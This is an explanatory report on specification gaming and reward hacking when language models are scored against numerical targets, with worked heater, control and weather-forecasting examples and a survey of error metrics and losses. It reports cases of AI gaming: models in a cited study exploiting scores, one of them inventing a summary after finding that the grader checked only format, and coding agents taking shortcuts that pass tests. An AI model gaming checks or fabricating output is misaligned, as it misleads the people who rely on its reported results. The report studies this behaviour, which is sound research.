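# Reward and specification problems when language models are used to hit numerical targets

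## A language model, a simulator and an error score

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, which can be numbers, machine settings or computer code. Engineers and researchers now use such models on tasks where the output has to match a reference, such as making a chemical process settle at a given temperature, keeping a vehicle on a planned path, or writing a program that reproduces a table of values. The reference trajectory is the sequence of values over time that the output should match. An error metric is the formula that turns the difference between the output and the reference into one number, and a tolerance is the largest difference that still counts as a match.

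A single number makes outputs easy to rank and to improve automatically. People usually want a small error as a means to a physical goal, such as a usable batch or a vehicle that arrives, but an output can have a small error without achieving that goal. Machine-learning researchers have written about this gap for a decade under the names reward hacking and specification gaming, at first mostly with examples from games and simulated robots. It now also matters to control engineers, who have begun to put language models inside loops that tune equipment against a score.

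### The scoring loop

Suppose a technician hardens resin parts in a heated box. The resin needs 25 minutes at 79 °C or more to harden, and it scorches above 85 °C. The physical goal is a hard, unscorched part. The technician writes down a target temperature schedule that should achieve this with a little room to spare. It starts at 20 °C, rises by 2 °C a minute for 30 minutes, then stays at 80 °C for another 30.

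The language model receives this target as text, together with a description of the box, and returns a heating power for each minute, or settings for a controller, or a program that computes the power. A simulator, which solves the equations for heat entering and leaving the box, turns that output into a temperature curve. (A real box with a thermometer can do the same job, more slowly.) Then a checker, the program that computes the error and decides whether an output passes, compares the curve with the reference. A common choice is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE:

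$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(y_t - r_t)^2}$$

Here $y_t$ is the temperature at minute $t$, $r_t$ is the reference at that minute, and $N$ is 60. In this example, the checker passes any run with an RMSE of 2 °C or less. The score is then added to the model's prompt or used to train it before the next round.

Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026) built this loop in full in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*. The output of a simulated chemical process should rise to 1 and stay there. The model returns the three gains of a PID controller, which set how strongly the controller responds to the present error, the error accumulated so far and the error's rate of change. The simulator runs the process for 4,000 seconds at ten readings a second. The checker passes the gains if the output enters and stays within ±5% of the target, overshoots by less than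 15%, and ends with a mean error below 1%. On 200 test processes, half of them simple and half more complex, two hosted models found passing gains within eight rounds in 75% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of process.

### Three uses of one score

The score can serve as feedback in the prompt. When a set of gains fails, Shou and colleagues' program adds a short description of what remains wrong (too much overshoot, slow settling) to the next prompt. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), describes the same pattern in ControlAgent, which also keeps earlier designs in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating them. The feedback does not change the model itself, and the method works only if the model uses the feedback. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that Shou and colleagues tested before giving it any special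 training, returned the same three gains round after round in every case it failed.

A score used as a selection rule is applied to outputs that already exist. In best-of-n, a search program draws n outputs, scores each one and keeps the best. Nosrati and colleagues describe a version for planning in which the model writes several candidate sequences of control actions and a simulator runs each of them. The program carries out the first actions of the best-scoring sequence, then repeats the process from the new state. The model need not receive the score. Many set-ups combine selection with feedback. For example, *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that, in one mode, returns the measurements after each attempt and keeps the best successful attempt out of three.

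In reinforcement learning (RL), the score becomes a reward, and training makes outputs with higher reward more likely. Shou and colleagues did this with Qwen3-0.6B. The model generated four sets of gains for each process. Unreadable or unstable gains received −1, safe gains that missed the limits received between −0.5 and 0, and passing gains received between 0.5 and 1. For example, if the four rewards are −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, their mean is 0.05 and their standard deviation is 0.71. The standardised rewards are then −1.47, −0.35, 0.77 and 1.05, and the update makes the two failures less likely and the two passes more likely. Before RL, the model had been trained on worked examples and solved 86.5% of the test cases at the first attempt. After RL, it solved 94.0%.

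The effect of a fault in the score depends on how the score is used. In a prompt, the fault misdirects one session. In a search, it favours the candidates that benefit from it, and sampling more candidates yields more of them. In RL, it changes the model itself, and the behaviour the model learns carries over to later tasks. Shou and colleagues warn that a better scalar reward does not ensure a safe or robust controller.

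### Proxy, misspecification and gaming

The heater's RMSE is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the physical goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. Their definition requires a proxy to correlate with the true objective in the situations that arise under some "base policy", an existing way of acting. In their traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when human drivers are on the road, so average speed is a fair proxy for commuting time. For the heater, the base policy could be the technician's own hand-set runs, in which a low RMSE has usually meant a sound part.

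Misspecification is a fault in the metric, tolerance or reward that lets a bad result score well or a good one score badly. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a proxy reward $\tilde r$ misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ranking of outputs under the true objective $r^{*}$. Two runs of the heater show such a reversal. One follows the reference exactly except for two minutes of the hold, when it overshoots by 8 °C and scorches the part. Its RMSE is $\sqrt{2 \times 64/60}$, or 1.46 °C, and it passes. The other stays 3 °C below the reference throughout the climb, catches up as the hold begins and yields a good part. Its RMSE is $\sqrt{30 \times 9/60}$, or 2.12 °C, and it fails. Having a program do the checking does not solve the problem, because automatic checks are objective but narrow, as Wang and colleagues point out.

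Goodhart's law applies when people rely on such a number. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The familiar wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the technician's past runs, RMSE and quality moved together because nobody had selected for RMSE. A strong search for low RMSE reaches runs unlike any of those, where the correlation may not hold.

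Specification gaming is scoring well in a way that defeats the physical goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. They found some gaming in every frontier model they tested. Some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during RL training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a score, as this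 report does.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy leaves the true result worse than it was under the base policy, before any optimisation. This excludes results that are merely mediocre, and the correlation requirement excludes metrics that never had anything to do with the goal. The verdict depends on the baseline, so if the base policy is a careless technician, a poor result may not count as reward hacking.

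*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all possible policies, including those that choose actions at random, this condition holds only in trivial cases, such as when a reward is constant or the proxy merely rescales the true reward. Outside those cases, some change in policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, but the result does not show that a given model, with a given amount of search, will find it.

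### Where the score and the part come apart

The scorched part owes its pass to the metric. RMSE spreads two very bad minutes over sixty, while the resin reacts to the peak.

A run that instead stays exactly 1.5 °C low from start to finish has an RMSE of 1.5 °C, and its curve looks excellent. But its hold is at 78.5 °C, where the resin never hardens. Here the fault is in the tolerance, because the technician allowed an error of 2 °C when the hold has only 1 °C to spare.

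A score that includes more than error has to weight its terms. Suppose the checker ranks passing runs by a penalty of one point for each degree of RMSE and one for each 0.1 kWh of electricity. The heater draws 3 kW during the hold, so switching it off eight minutes early saves 0.4 kWh, or four points. The box then cools by about 1 °C a minute, which adds roughly 1.8 °C of RMSE to an otherwise perfect run. That run still passes, and its penalty is about two points lower than if the heater had stayed on, but the part is under-hardened.

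Measurement can go wrong even when every formula is right. A thermometer beside the heating element may read 80 °C while the part is at 74 °C. In the experimental box used in *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026), the air was hottest around the heater. Averaging hides more, because it removes the differences between readings. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had language models set the power of two small laboratory heaters, one of them under a cooling fan, to keep their average temperature at a target. The checking step accepted new settings if they brought the average closer to the target. In one case, a model gave both heaters equal power and overheated the one that was already hotter. A rule about the average allows this, since one heater at 90 °C and another at 70 °C meet an average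 target of 80 °C exactly.

Finally, the test conditions may differ from those in use. If the box loses heat in proportion to the temperature difference with the room, a fixed power that holds 80 °C in a 20 °C room holds only 70 °C in a 10 °C room. A schedule of fixed powers can therefore have zero error in the simulator and still spoil the parts made in winter. A controller that reads a thermometer would correct for the cold, provided the heater has power to spare.

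These faults need different repairs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals, which people fix by changing what they reward, from under-constrained environments, which they fix by removing bugs or enforcing previously unstated limits. Under that division, fixing the heater's reward means rewriting its metric, tolerance and weights, while fixing its environment means moving the thermometer and improving the simulator. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, since reward and environment define the task together.

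### Gaming, plain failure and overfitting

Many of the failures in these loops are ordinary mistakes. In experiments by Vyas and Mercangöz, a model asked to predict a heater's temperature 30 seconds ahead answered 309.5 K. The governing equation gives 306.2 K, so comparing the two exposes the error. The errors they report include ignoring heat loss and covering the whole interval in a single calculation step.

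Overfitting is harder to spot, because the score looks good at first. A controller tuned on one temperature curve may follow it closely and do badly on the next. The usual remedy is to hold back some tests. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses the gap between visible and held-out test results to measure how far the visible score overstates a program's quality. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero.

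*SpecBench* calls this a reward-hacking gap. Overfitting and gaming the metric do overlap, for instance when a program simply stores the expected answers, but they are worth distinguishing. Fresh test cases reveal overfitting, because the error rises on them, but they don't reveal a run that games the metric itself. The early switch-off, for example, would win on every curve with a similar hold under the same penalty. In *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, an agent's shortcut passed both the visible and the held-out tests in three cases, because the tests covered the problem badly. Other attempts at gaming failed even the visible tests. Failing held-out tests is therefore evidence of gaming, but gaming can't be defined that way.

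A good score can also mislead when the output has neither fault. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B solved 31 of the 200 processes set by Shou and colleagues. In 25 of those, its gains matched those of a worked example in the prompt, digit for digit. The controllers worked in simulation, but the pass rate was a poor measure of whether the model could tune a controller.

None of this requires intent on the model's part. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to misspecification of the task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. Similarly, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that training optimises a policy for the reward the designer implemented, even if the designer had something else in mind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, adds that qualities nobody measures can stay neglected without any malicious agent. In the heater example, a random-number generator could replace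 the model. If it drew enough heating schedules, and we discarded those outside the tolerance and kept the one with the lowest penalty, that schedule would tend to be one that stops heating early.

Some models produce text that looks purposeful. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise a set of articles, but one of the files was empty. The model opened the scoring code, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary for the empty file. The code would have given the same score to a model that invented a summary out of habit.

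## Choosing the error metric

Each error metric discards different information about the curve it scores. RMSE ignores when each error occurs and whether it is above or below the target, and it can give a brief spike the same score as a long, small offset. Whether that matters depends on the process, so anyone who chooses a metric is also judging which errors do physical harm.

### Errors at each moment

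Let $e_t = y_t - r_t$ be the error at time $t$. Besides RMSE, engineers commonly use three formulas:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}|e_t| \qquad E_{\max} = \max_t |e_t| \qquad E_{\text{final}} = |e_N|$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) weights every degree of error equally. It suits harms that accumulate in proportion to the error, such as wasted heat. The root mean square error (RMSE) squares the errors first, so a single error of 8 °C weighs as much as 64 errors of 1 °C, and minimizing RMSE favors many small errors over a large one. The maximum error depends only on the worst moment, which suits things that crack or burn. The final-point error depends only on the last reading, so it doesn't constrain the temperatures before it.

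The three heater runs described earlier come out as follows, in °C:

| Run | MAE | RMSE | Maximum | Final | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 °C too hot for two minutes of the hold | 0.27 | 1.46 | 8 | 0 | scorched |
| 3 °C too cool during the climb | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 | 0 | good |
| 1.5 °C too cool throughout | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | never hardens |

Only the second run makes a usable part, but it isn't the sole winner in any column. MAE and RMSE are lowest for the scorched part, and the maximum error is lowest for the part that never hardens. The final-point error doesn't distinguish the good part from the scorched one. All four formulas weight errors equally whether they occur during the climb or the hold, and whether the temperature is too high or too low, but the resin responds differently in each case. The time spent at 79 °C or more and the peak temperature are simpler measures that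 work better here. The first run spent about 30 minutes at 79 °C or more and peaked at 88 °C, the second spent about 30 minutes and peaked at 80 °C, and the third spent no time there.

Some metrics keep the sign of the error. One is the integrated error, listed in Caltech's *Other Time Domain Specifications*, a reference page for control engineers. It sums $e_t$ over time, so too much and too little cancel. The page calls this metric a natural choice when the product flows into a mixing tank, where they also cancel physically. In other settings it can mislead badly. An undamped oscillation around the target, for example, has an integrated error of zero. Errors can also cancel across space, as in the experiments by Vyas and Mercangöz, where the average across two laboratory heaters did not reveal that one was overheated.

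### A late pulse and a flat line

RMSE can be lower for an output that misses an event entirely than for one that reproduces it late. Suppose the reference is zero throughout a ten-second window except for a one-second pulse of height 1. An output with a perfect pulse one second late is wrong by 1 for two seconds, first when the pulse should have come and then when it did, so its RMSE is $\sqrt{2/10}$, or 0.447. An output that stays at zero is wrong by 1 only during the reference pulse, so its RMSE is $\sqrt{1/10}$, or 0.316.

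Switching to MAE doesn't help, because the late pulse still scores 0.2 and the flat line 0.1. The maximum error is 1 for both. A pulse that is late by $d$ seconds, up to one second, has a mean squared error of $2d/10$, so it beats the flat line only if the delay is less than half the width of the pulse. Shorter pulses therefore need more exact timing to beat the flat line. Ranking a late pulse below no pulse is wrong for a valve that must open once, at roughly the right time, but may well be right for a spark that must fire at one point in an engine's cycle.

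Measures that ignore timing reverse the order. Dynamic time warping (DTW) first lines up the two curves by stretching them in time, then adds the differences that remain:

$$\text{DTW}(y,r) = \min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}|y_i - r_j|$$

Here $\pi$ is an alignment, a list of pairs of readings that starts with both first readings, ends with both last ones, skips none and never moves backwards. The discrete Fréchet distance uses the same alignments but replaces the sum with the largest difference in any pair. It is usually pictured as the shortest leash that lets a person and a dog each walk to the end of one of the curves without turning back. At ten readings a second, the DTW and Fréchet distances are both zero for the late pulse, while for the flat line they are 10 and 1 respectively.

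Because DTW and Fréchet distance allow readings to be matched across different times, they can miss a harmful delay. A heater run might wait at 20 °C for 25 minutes, then climb exactly as the reference does and reach 80 °C with five minutes left. Both distances would be zero, because the alignment can pair the last few readings with the reference's entire 30-minute hold. The resin needs 25 minutes at temperature but would get about five. Engineers can cap how far an alignment may shift a reading, but they have to base the cap on how much delay the process can tolerate.

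A third measure drops order as well as timing. The distance to the path takes each position in the output, finds the nearest point anywhere on the reference, and averages the gaps:

$$D_{\text{path}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j \lVert y_i - r_j\rVert$$

Measuring the distance from each output to the nearest point on the path suits a cutting tool or a vehicle that has to stay on a line at whatever speed it can manage. However, a vehicle that never leaves the start has zero error. Adding the reverse measure, from each point on the path to the nearest output, catches the parked vehicle but not one that drives the route backwards. Displacement error, common in driving research, catches both by comparing positions at equal times, but it also penalizes output that has the right shape and arrives late.

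### How squared error favours overshoot

A metric can also favour the wrong shape of response. Control textbooks often use a standard second-order system, which describes a mass on a spring or a motor that positions a load. Two numbers set its behaviour: the natural frequency $\omega$, which sets the speed, and the damping ratio $\zeta$, which sets how quickly oscillations die away. If the target jumps from 0 to 1 at time zero, the integral of the squared error over all later time is

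$$\text{ISE} = \int_0^\infty e(t)^2\,dt = \frac{1+4\zeta^2}{4\zeta\omega} = \frac{1}{4\zeta\omega} + \frac{\zeta}{\omega}$$

The first term falls as damping rises because the ringing stops sooner, while the second grows because the system approaches its target more slowly. Their sum is smallest at $\zeta = 0.5$. For any damping below 1, the overshoot is $e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$.

| Damping ratio | Squared error, relative to the best | Overshoot |
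|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 1.06 | 5% |
| 1.0 | 1.25 | none |

An optimiser that minimises squared error will choose a 16% overshoot over a 5% one for an improvement of about 6% in the metric. It will also rank a response that overshoots by 37% above one that doesn't overshoot. Every response starts with an error of 1, the full height of the step, and squaring gives most of the weight to this early period. A lightly damped system gets through it quickly, and its later, smaller swings add little to the total once squared. In a lift or a crane, those swings may be the main thing to avoid. The checker that Shou and colleagues built for chemical processes requires an overshoot below 15%, so it would reject the 16% response that squared error ranks first.

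Other integrals move the optimum. For the absolute error, a control textbook from O'Reilly puts the best damping ratio at approximately 0.7. The same book's section on time-weighted absolute error, *The ITAE Performance Criterion for Optimizing the Transient Response*, also arrives at 0.7 for the second-order system. That criterion is

$$\text{ITAE} = \int_0^\infty t\,|e(t)|\,dt$$

Multiplying the error by $t$ gives little weight to the unavoidable error at the start and heavy weight to error that persists. The choice of criterion therefore depends on whether a fast first approach or a quick end to the disturbance matters more. For more complex systems, the book derives its standard designs by varying one coefficient at a time until the time-weighted integral stops falling.

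Before computers made it easy to integrate the error over the whole response, engineers often tuned controllers to a single feature of the curve. A traditional rule, quarter-amplitude damping, requires each peak of the error to be a quarter of the one before. NPTEL's course notes *Feedback controller* work through a case in which this rule gives one equation with two unknown settings, so infinitely many controllers satisfy it. An integral takes the whole response into account, though it still trades one part of the curve against another.

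### Squared error and the average path

The formula also determines the best answer when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that the available information $x$ leaves several outcomes $y$ possible. For any single answer $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-c)^2 \mid x] = \text{Var}(y \mid x) + (\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] - c)^2$$

The variance doesn't depend on $c$, so setting $c$ to the conditional mean minimizes expected squared error. The conditional median minimizes expected absolute error, and the most likely value is most often exactly right.

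The average of several possible paths may not be a possible path itself. Suppose recorded drivers pass a tree one metre to its left half the time and one metre to its right the other half. A model that always predicts "left" has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. A model that always predicts a path straight into the tree has a squared error of 1, so the path with the best score is one that no driver took. Absolute error doesn't rule this path out either, because every path between the two sides has the same average error of 1.

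The same happens with the pulse. If it is equally likely to come in any of the ten seconds, a flat line at height 0.1 minimizes the expected squared error, with an RMSE of 0.30. Predicting the pulse in one particular second gives an RMSE of 0.42.

This problem arises when a model learns to predict a curve from past records, or when one schedule has to work under several possible disturbances. If the prompt contains the whole reference and the simulator has no randomness, there is nothing to average over, so the problem doesn't occur.

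### Blurred weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the best-measured case. Around 2023, neural networks that learn from past weather began to match or beat the leading physics-based forecasts. Most were trained on mean squared error, and their maps were too smooth. Forecasters already called the cause the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it didn't. A forecast with no storm is penalized only for the miss, like the flat line.

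Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show how much smoothing squared error calls for. Let the true quantity vary with a standard deviation of 1, and let the forecast vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ and have correlation $\rho$ with the truth. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho$$

which is smallest when $\sigma = \rho$. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast with realistic variation scores 1.0, and the same forecast shrunk to half its variation scores 0.75. The shrinking has improved the score by a quarter without any gain in knowledge. Below a correlation of 0.5, a realistic forecast scores worse than one that predicts the long-term average every day.

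Small weather features are harder to predict than large ones, so they fade from forecasts first. Subich and colleagues followed the training of a coarse version of GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts in six-hour steps. They found that the strength of features about 400 km across closely tracked how well the model could predict them. In the full version's five-day forecasts, features with a wavelength of about 1,250 km had already lost a quarter of their energy, even though the grid spacing was a quarter of a degree (about 28 km at the equator).

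Their remedy changes one factor in the loss. At each spatial scale $k$, let $P_k$ be the energy in the forecast, $Q_k$ the energy in the real weather and $C_k$ the correlation between them. The squared error splits into two parts:

$$\text{MSE} = \sum_k \left(\sqrt{P_k}-\sqrt{Q_k}\right)^2 + 2\sqrt{P_k Q_k}\,(1-C_k)$$

The second part is the penalty for being uncorrelated, and a model can lower it by shrinking $P_k$. The new loss replaces $\sqrt{P_k Q_k}$ with the larger of $P_k$ and $Q_k$, so shrinking $P_k$ no longer helps. Retraining GraphCast with this loss took about 26 GPU-days, compared with roughly a GPU-year to train a model of similar size from scratch. The effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. Five days ahead, both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across the tropical cyclones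 of summer 2022, the retrained model removed the extra weakness the original had added, and the two versions' position errors were equivalent.

The two resolution figures measure slightly different things. The original model's limit is the scale at which it has too little energy, while the retrained model's is the scale at which it has too much. A version retrained only on single six-hour steps produced more of this spurious detail, and its resolution was only about 450 km. Subich and colleagues also warn against applying the correction to a whole map without separating the scales, because the corrected metric could then let a model make up for missing fine detail by exaggerating the coarse features.

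### Scoring a set of forecasts

Another way out is to stop asking for a single answer. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rates a whole distribution against the one value that occurred. *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction* (2025) trains a weather model on it and gives this form:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is the outcome. The first term is the average error, and the second lowers the score for spread. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) points out that a single forecast has no spread, so its score is just the absolute error. In the tree example, a forecast that puts half its probability on each side has an average error of 1 and a reduction of 0.5 for spread, so it scores 0.5. Always predicting left scores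 1 on average, and so does driving into the tree, so the honest forecast now scores best.

CRPS is strictly proper, so only the true distribution achieves the best expected score, but this holds for one quantity at a time. A set of predicted paths could jump from one side of the road to the other at every metre and still score perfectly at each point. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports realistic joint patterns despite training on single-location scores. It gets them by putting the randomness into the network's parameters, which it says requires a suitable architecture. In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts instead tested a version of the loss that scores different spatial scales separately.

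Compute was an obstacle, since this kind of training has to run several forecasts for every example. *U-Cast* (2026) first trains a model on ordinary absolute error and switches to CRPS only for the last 15% of the training budget. Adding a model to its ensemble takes 1.2 days on one H200 chip, about a hundredth of the compute of the 2025 model with random parameters. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) treats CRPS training as a special case of a broader method, in which the network also learns to restore future weather maps from noisy copies. The network still produces each forecast in one step.

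Someone who needs one heating schedule or one route can't follow a whole distribution, so they have to pick one option from it. Averaging the options can fail, because the average of a route that passes to the left of a tree and one that passes to the right can run into the tree.

### When the score reads digits

Language models add another metric because they normally learn numbers as text. Their standard training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, where a token is a piece of text that may be a single digit or a group of digits. If the target is 10.00, an answer of 9.99 doesn't match it at any character position, while 10.90 matches at four of the five positions, although its error is ninety times as large.

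In training the comparison is slightly fairer, because the model is given the correct earlier digits when it predicts each new one. A model that leans towards 9.99 then fails at the first digit, and one that leans towards 10.90 fails at the first decimal. If each gave the right digit a probability of 5%, each has a loss of $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0, at that digit, regardless of the size of the numerical error. As Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, mistaking a 3 for a 4 is penalized as much as mistaking it for a 7.

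What counts as one mistake also depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens, which varies among commercial models. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) argues that models that split numbers differently learn arithmetic under different training signals, even from the same data. Its survey of 120 papers on numerical reasoning found that researchers widely overlook these differences.

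Cross-entropy can be defended on the grounds that it is also strictly proper, so with unlimited data a model would learn the true distribution of answers, from which we could compute any summary we wanted. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) takes this approach, training with cross-entropy and then combining several sampled answers into one prediction. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, prove two limits to this defence. First, the most likely answer can be far from the mean even if the distribution is perfect. If 0 has a probability of 51% and 10 has 49%, the most likely answer is 0 and the mean is 4.9. Averaging sampled answers solves this problem. Second, a slightly wrong distribution can still have a badly wrong mean, because cross-entropy penalises misplaced probability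 equally whether it falls on 100 or 1,000.

### Training that takes account of distance

Number Token Loss adds a penalty for distance. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, tried two versions, where $p_j$ is the probability of digit $j$ and $y$ is the correct digit:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \Big(y - \sum_j p_j\, j\Big)^2 \qquad L_{\text{WAS}} = \sum_j p_j\,|y - j|$$

The squared version has the same problem as the tree. If the correct digit is 4 and the model puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8, the average is 4 and the penalty is zero. The second version gives a penalty of 4 in that case and reaches zero only when all the probability is on the correct digit. Zausinger and colleagues add it to cross-entropy with a weight of 0.3, which makes the loss about 1% slower to compute.

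The share of exactly correct answers rose from 64% to 75% on a large set of mathematics questions, and from 37% to 43% on questions harder than those in training. On a task of rating the humour of jokes, RMSE fell from 2.01 to 1.81, level with a model that had a dedicated numerical output. Most of that gain depended on splitting numbers into single digits; with the model's original tokens, RMSE fell only to 1.97. *HouseholdBench* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the economic behaviour of households, also found the loss better than plain fine-tuning for numbers and probabilities.

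The loss still weights all digits equally, a limitation that Zausinger and colleagues acknowledge. If the target is 100, the answers 101 and 200 incur the same penalty because each has one digit that is off by one.

Researchers disagree about whether to add the distance between digits to the training loss. Zuo and colleagues build a smoother measure of similarity between number tokens and report consistent gains over cross-entropy and earlier distance losses. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *DEL* that language models also use digits as symbols, as in dates and addresses, and that a fixed distance conflicts with what the models have learned. Their loss rewards confidence in the correct digit. It averaged 55.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks without a distance term and 54.3% with one, compared with 53.8% for Number Token Loss and 52.9% for plain cross-entropy.

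Those percentages count only exact answers, so, like cross-entropy, they ignore how far off a wrong answer is. Zheng and colleagues also measured the average error on one set of school mathematics problems, using a logarithmic scale. Number Token Loss raised accuracy on these problems from 54.0% to 55.1%, but it also raised the average error from 0.72 to 0.78. Zheng and colleagues' own loss lowered the error to 0.63. Accuracy can therefore improve while the average error gets worse, and the size of the error matters more to someone who has to hit a numerical target within a tolerance.

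A second line of work scores the whole number. Lukasik and colleagues average the candidate answers, weighted by the model's probabilities, and train on the squared distance between that average and the target. In predicting star ratings from music reviews with a 2-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning gave an RMSE of 1.16. Averaging the same model's answers gave 0.88, and training on the average gave 0.50. The gap was much smaller on a test of sentence similarity, 0.59 against 0.54. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) also found that training on squared error beat cross-entropy, lowering average percentage error by 1.11 percentage points. The method of Lukasik and colleagues only requires the average to be right. A model trained this way could split its probability between the lowest and highest ratings, so a single sampled answer may be neither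 accurate nor plausible. *REAL* (2026), which extends the approach to reinforcement learning for models that grade text, uses a loss that combines squared error with a cross-entropy term, which discourages such splits.

Reinforcement learning can base the reward on the finished number. In *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) let a model write out a complete number, convert it to a value and give a reward of minus the squared error. If the correct value is 100, an answer of 101 therefore gets a much higher reward than 200. On 100 prediction tasks with tabular data, the average RMSE was 0.515 with this reward, compared with 0.533 after cross-entropy training and 0.531 when Number Token Loss was added.

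Chen and colleagues' second experiment, on predicting how fast graphics-chip programs run, shows how much a conclusion can depend on the metric. Further training with cross-entropy slightly improved the ranking of fast and slow programs, raising the rank correlation from 0.536 to 0.555, but it also raised RMSE from 1.1 to 16.4. The reward-trained model kept RMSE at 1.1 and reached a rank correlation of 0.598. But it explained no more variance than always guessing the average would, so it was useful for sorting programs and close to useless for predicting their times. Its training reward used a modified squared error, with rescaled targets and a capped penalty to keep a few extreme values from dominating. The model's answers also became less varied, which lowers the chance that a large batch of samples contains a very good one.

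Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, apply CRPS to entire numbers without sampling any answers. They write every number with the same count of digits, largest place first. Values from 440 to 449 then all begin with 44, so the probability of that range is the probability of writing those two digits. Adding the probabilities of a few such blocks gives the probability of any interval, even on a grid of a million values, and the CRPS can be computed from these interval probabilities. If the model is certain of its answer, the penalty is the absolute error, so when the true value is 10, the penalty is 0.01 for 9.99 and 0.90 for 10.90. The same method can also train a model to treat a rounded thermometer reading of "80" as any value from 79.5 up to 80.5.

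Even a loss that measures numerical distance perfectly measures only the error in the numbers the model writes. When those numbers are controller settings, the error that matters is in the system's response. In the second-order system, an error of 0.2 in the damping ratio raises the squared error of the response by 6% when the ratio goes from 0.5 to 0.7, but more than doubles it when the ratio goes from 0.3 to 0.1.

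## Setting the tolerance

Someone has to decide how much error still counts as a match, whichever metric is used. The heater's technician allowed too much, and the RMSE formula could not have revealed the mistake. Many tolerances are unrelated to any physical need because people take them from a software library's defaults or copy them from an earlier task.

### Absolute and relative tolerance

Most programs that compare numbers use this test:

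$$|y - r| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\cdot|r|$$

Here $y$ is an output value and $r$ is the reference value. The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed amount in the signal's own units. The relative tolerance, rtol, is a fraction of the reference value. The test usually applies to each value separately, and a single failure rejects the whole output. NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work, defaults to an rtol of 0.00001 and an atol of 0.00000001.

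A relative tolerance alone is too strict where the reference crosses zero, because the permitted error approaches zero there. Suppose the reference is a sine wave between −1 and 1 that repeats every second, and the output is the same wave one millisecond late. The output is never off by more than 0.0063, but with an rtol of 1% and no atol, it fails for more than a third of each cycle, around the zero crossings. An atol of 0.007 would accept the whole wave.

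Some number formats also store very small values coarsely. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark that grades code for AI chips by its relative error, warns that rejecting values near zero would penalise correct programs for the coarseness of the format. Relative tolerance also depends on where a scale puts its zero. Two percent of 80 °C is 1.6 °C, but two percent of the same temperature in kelvin, 353 K, is about 7 K.

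An absolute tolerance has the opposite weakness. If the whole signal is smaller than atol, almost any small output passes.

### When zero is close enough

Softmax is an operation that turns $N$ numbers into $N$ positive shares that add up to 1:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

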